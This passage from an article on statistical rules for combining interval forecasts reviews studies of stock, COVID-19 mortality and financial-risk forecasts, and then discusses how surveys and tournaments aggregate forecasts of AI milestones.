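Ten questions per domain are too few to estimate a hit rate precisely. On ten independent questions, a rule with a true hit rate of exactly 90% would get all ten right 35% of the time and eight or fewer right 26% of the time. The German data can therefore show that Enveloping and Averaging differ greatly, but they can't distinguish a true hit rate of 85% from one of 95%. The 48 Chicago questions give a more precise estimate, with a standard error of about 6 points if they are independent. Quartiles' 81.5% is then compatible with a true rate several points above or below the target, though the gap between it and the rules that stayed at or below 65% is harder to attribute to chance.

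Repeating the draw 100 times doesn't solve this problem, because every draw uses the same questions. Any two random draws of 64 judges from the 95 also share about 43 judges on average.

The 40 stocks may also amount to fewer than 40 independent tests. If their prices all came from the same period, a single fall in the market could have pushed many of them outside the students' intervals at once. An unusually calm quarter would have made the students look better calibrated than they were.

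The results for trimming are the least reliable, partly because Park and Budescu seem to have trimmed the whole pool before forming groups. Their ranking is also suspicious, because they report that exterior trimming at 10% did worst in both domains. For the same groups, exterior trimming at 25% gives either the same intervals or narrower ones inside them, so its hit rate can't be higher. The reversal might come from separate pools and random draws, or from a mistake in the code.

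Symmetric trimming at 25% left only 47 judges, so all 100 draws of a group of 47 must have contained the same people. The comparison of Quartiles with Averaging, Median and Enveloping does not have this problem, because those rules used the full pool of 95. Judgment and Decision Making posted the judges' answers with the paper, so anyone could redo the trimming inside each group and see whether the order changes.

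## Later tests, and the combining of ranges for AI timelines

Quartiles has had surprisingly little direct testing since 2015. Han and Budescu, Taylor and Taylor, and Taylor and Wang all cite the paper that proposed it, but none of them tested the rule. It is also absent from the rules that Taylor and Taylor list from two other studies, by Gaba and colleagues and by Grushka-Cockayne and Jose. But most of these researchers tested Median, whose intervals always lie inside those of Quartiles, and several tested Enveloping, whose intervals always lie outside. Their results therefore give some idea of how Quartiles would have performed.

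### Professionals and students

In *Combining Interval Forecasts*, Gaba and colleagues built a model of interval forecasts, used it to simulate several simple rules for combining them, and then tested the rules on real forecasts by professionals. They report that the real results closely matched the model. The best rule depended on how overconfident the forecasters were and how much their forecasts depended on one another.

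The real forecasts were 90% intervals. Employees of a brokerage firm gave some of them, for financial quantities, and participants in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters gave the rest, for the American economy. According to Taylor and Taylor, exterior trimming did very well on some of these data, but it would have been a terrible choice for the German traders because it narrows the combined interval. We therefore can't infer from a panel's being professionals whether its intervals should be widened or narrowed.

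Han and Budescu returned to the stock forecasts from Illinois, this time with 60 students, and compared Averaging with Median at three levels of confidence. The table shows how far the hit rate was from the target when they combined the intervals of all 60 students. There were 40 stocks, so each one changes the hit rate by 2.5 percentage points.

| Target | Averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 points (7 stocks) | 15 points (6 stocks) |
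| 70% | 7.5 points (3 stocks) | 2.5 points (1 stock) |
| 90% | 2.5 points (1 stock) | 0 |

Median was perfectly calibrated at 90%, with intervals that contained 36 of the 40 prices. Averaging was off by only one stock, so a slightly different set of stocks could have put Averaging ahead.

When Averaging combined the intervals of all 60 students instead of pairs, its error at the 90% level fell from 8 points to 2.5, but its error at the 50% level rose slightly, from 16.8 points to 17.5. The students' own 50% intervals were too wide, so the combined ones almost certainly contained more than half of the prices, and centring them more accurately only makes them contain more.

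Han and Budescu also tested relying on the best judges instead of combining everyone's estimates. They used the students' estimates of the chance that each stock would end above $20. They ranked the students on a random half of the stocks, scored the top ones on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The top 5% (three people) beat 64% of the group on average in the second half, while the median of everyone's estimates beat 83%. Rankings on the two halves had a typical correlation of only 0.30, which suggests that much of the top students' apparent skill was luck.

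### Deaths from COVID-19

Intervals from computer models can also be combined. Taylor and Taylor describe a 2020 study in which Grushka-Cockayne and Jose combined 95% intervals from statistical methods for the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition. The median and interior trimming did best overall. Interior trimming widens the combined interval, so its success suggests that many of the methods' intervals were too narrow.

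Taylor and Taylor's 2020 study used forecasts of cumulative COVID-19 deaths that 36 teams had submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection. The forecasts covered the 50 American states, the District of Columbia and the whole country, one to four weeks ahead. The researchers judged the 95% intervals by a score equivalent to the Q-score multiplied by −40, so lower is better.

| Rule | Under 1,000 deaths (22 states) | 1,000–10,000 deaths (25 states) | Over 10,000 deaths (4 states and the US) |
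|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Median | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Symmetric trimming, 20% from each end | 95 | 563 | 12,833 |
| Exterior trimming, 20% | 127 | 683 | 15,905 |
| Interior trimming, 20% | 183 | 1,056 | 11,123 |
| Enveloping | 843 | 4,604 | 21,072 |

In the 47 places with fewer deaths (including the District of Columbia), the main problem was a few extreme forecasts. Median and symmetric trimming, which leave these out, did far better than Averaging, while interior trimming, which keeps them, did slightly worse. Enveloping's scores were eight to ten times as bad as Median's.

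The median method's 95% bounds in these places were already close to where they should have been, so the quartile method would probably have widened the intervals without capturing many more of the true values. It would at least have limited the effect of the wild forecasts, as long as they made up less than a quarter of the bounds on either side.

The results differed for the five series with the most deaths. All the main rules set upper bounds too low for these series, so a rule with a higher upper bound had an advantage, and light interior trimming scored best. Quartiles might have helped here. But the evidence is weak, since there are only five series, they cover about four months, and one is a national total that includes the other four.

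The ranking also changed over time. *Combining probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023) extended the comparison to 40 weeks. Median was very useful early in the pandemic, but Averaging was preferable afterwards. Once the teams had a track record, the best results could come from a weighted average in which a team with half the past error of another got twice the weight.

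With another year of data, Median again did better than Averaging. Taylor and Taylor's 2022 study drew on 60 models and ran to January 2022. They found Median 65% better than Averaging on 95% intervals for cumulative deaths. For new weekly deaths, Median was only 8% better, and the weighted average did better than either. On a score that covers intervals at all levels, Median's lead for cumulative deaths was 9% in the first half of the period and 66% in the second. The researchers attributed the difference to outlying forecasts.

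They also tried combining only the compartmental models, which simulate how people move between groups such as the susceptible, the infected and the recovered. This improved Averaging for cumulative deaths by 40%, nearly as much as switching to Median with every model included (43%). So people combining forecasts can deal with outliers either by choosing the panel's members carefully or by using a rule that ignores extreme forecasts. The second is easier when nobody knows in advance which members will forecast badly.

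### Ninety models of financial risk

Taylor and Wang applied the trimming rules to forecasts of financial risk. Banks forecast two numbers for the next day's return on an investment. Value-at-risk is the level the return should fall below on only 2.5% of days, and expected shortfall is the average return on those days. Taylor and Wang treated the two as the upper and lower bounds of an interval, combined the forecasts of 90 methods for six stock indices, and tested the results on 1,800 days. They used past data to choose how much to trim.

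The researchers measured how much each rule improved on a simple benchmark, which takes its forecasts straight from the last 250 days of returns, and found small differences between the rules.

| Rule | 90 methods | 6 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 14.1% | 13.6% |
| Median | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Symmetric trimming | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Interior trimming | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Probability averaging | 14.4% | 13.8% |
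| Best weighted average | 14.5% | 14.9% |

Probability averaging was the only rule without performance-based weights to pass all four calibration tests on all six indices. Taylor and Wang attribute this to the 90 methods' tendency to underestimate risk, which Probability averaging offsets by giving more extreme forecasts. When they combined only six methods, chosen to be accurate and unlike one another, Probability averaging lost its advantage over Median, and weighting by past performance did best.

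Quartiles would be a poor choice for this task because it always moves the bounds of an interval apart. The expected shortfall and the value-at-risk can be written as an interval, but both needed to move down to fit the data. Quartiles would correctly make the expected shortfall more extreme, but it would move the value-at-risk closer to zero and so understate the risk.

The best rule for combining lower bounds may differ from the best rule for combining upper bounds. Ke, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, report that averaging quantiles can be better for one part of a distribution and averaging probabilities for another.

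### Choosing the most central interval

All the rules so far, except Probability averaging, handle the lower and upper bounds separately. The Median interval may therefore take its lower bound from one judge and its upper bound from another, and may not resemble any judge's interval. Handling the bounds separately also ignores that if one of a judge's bounds is absurd, there is less reason to trust the other.

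Taylor (2026), in *Probabilistic forecast aggregation with statistical depth*, treats each interval's two bounds together, as a point on a graph with the lower bound on one axis and the upper bound on the other. The rule picks the most central point. One measure of centrality is halfspace depth, the smallest number of points that a straight line through a given point can leave on one side, counting any on the line. A point at the outer edge of the group has a depth of one, because some line through it leaves every other point on the other side.

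For the eight Orinoco intervals, the deepest point is 1,600–2,200. Every line through it has at least three points on each side, counting the point itself, while each of the other points has some line through it with two or fewer on one side. The rule therefore returns one judge's interval unchanged. That interval happens to contain the river's length of 2,140 kilometres, while the Median interval of 1,400–2,050 misses it despite being slightly wider.

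Picking the most central of many narrow intervals will usually give a narrow interval, which matters if the judges are overconfident. Taylor therefore offers versions that use depth to decide which intervals to trim, or that weight depth to control the width of the result, and illustrates them with surveys of professional economic forecasters. The basic version has not yet proved better than Median. On the pool of 90 risk methods, Taylor and Wang found that it improved on the benchmark by 14.0%, against 14.2% for Median, so the two are practically equal.

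### How surveys combine AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability are also ranges, and researchers combine them in much the same ways. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen by each of three dates. The first format amounts to an 80% interval with a median, like the three-point format that Soll and Klayman tested.

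Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. A gamma curve starts at the present and has a long right tail, so unlike a normal curve, it puts no probability in the past. They then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. This is the second version of Probability averaging, with gamma curves instead of normal ones. The combined curve gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

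Because this method keeps all the disagreement, a minority can determine the early part of the curve. If a fifth of the researchers each thought there was an even chance by 2027, their answers alone would bring the combined probability to 10%, even if everyone else thought it impossible by then. So the curve's 10% year is not the year a typical researcher would give. The median of the researchers' own 10% years would be closer to that, but it would hide the minority's view.

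Timelines also differ from river lengths in that the milestone may never happen. Suppose eight people give 90% ranges and three of them answer "never" for the upper bound. Averaging then gives no finite upper bound, and neither does Quartiles, because more than a quarter of the upper bounds are infinite. Median still gives a year. Under Probability averaging, the result depends on how likely the three think "never" is. If each of them puts it at 20% and the other five put it at zero, the average is 7.5%. That is more than the 5% that a 90% range leaves above it, so the upper bound is again "never". If the three say 10% instead, the average is 3.75% and the upper bound is a definite year. A gamma curve hides this problem because it gives "never" a probability of zero.

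The wording of a question can matter more than the rule for combining answers. The same survey asked when all human occupations would be fully automatable, and the combined curve for that question reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be much closer. If the wording of a question moves most of the answers in the same direction, combining them does not remove the shift, however many people take part.

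### Checking the ranges

Calibration is hard to measure in a survey on human-level AI. Such a survey can have thousands of judges, but its one main question can produce only a single hit or miss. The German data, by comparison, had 95 judges and 20 questions with known answers.

Nearer milestones give some evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. It summarised each group's forecasts by their median. One question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' central estimate was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

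The superforecasters' 90% range began after 2025, while the experts' range just included it. Using the lower quartile of the superforecasters' lower bounds, instead of the median, would have extended their range back to 2025 if a quarter of them had set their lower bounds that early. The median doesn't show whether they did, because it doesn't measure how much they disagreed.

Participants in the tournament also forecast how well AI would do on three standard tests, and progress was again faster than most of them expected. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. These four errors are related, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been too low on every question. Averaging can't remove a shared error like this. A rule that produces wider ranges can allow for it, but four related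 outcomes are far too few to show how much wider the ranges should have been.
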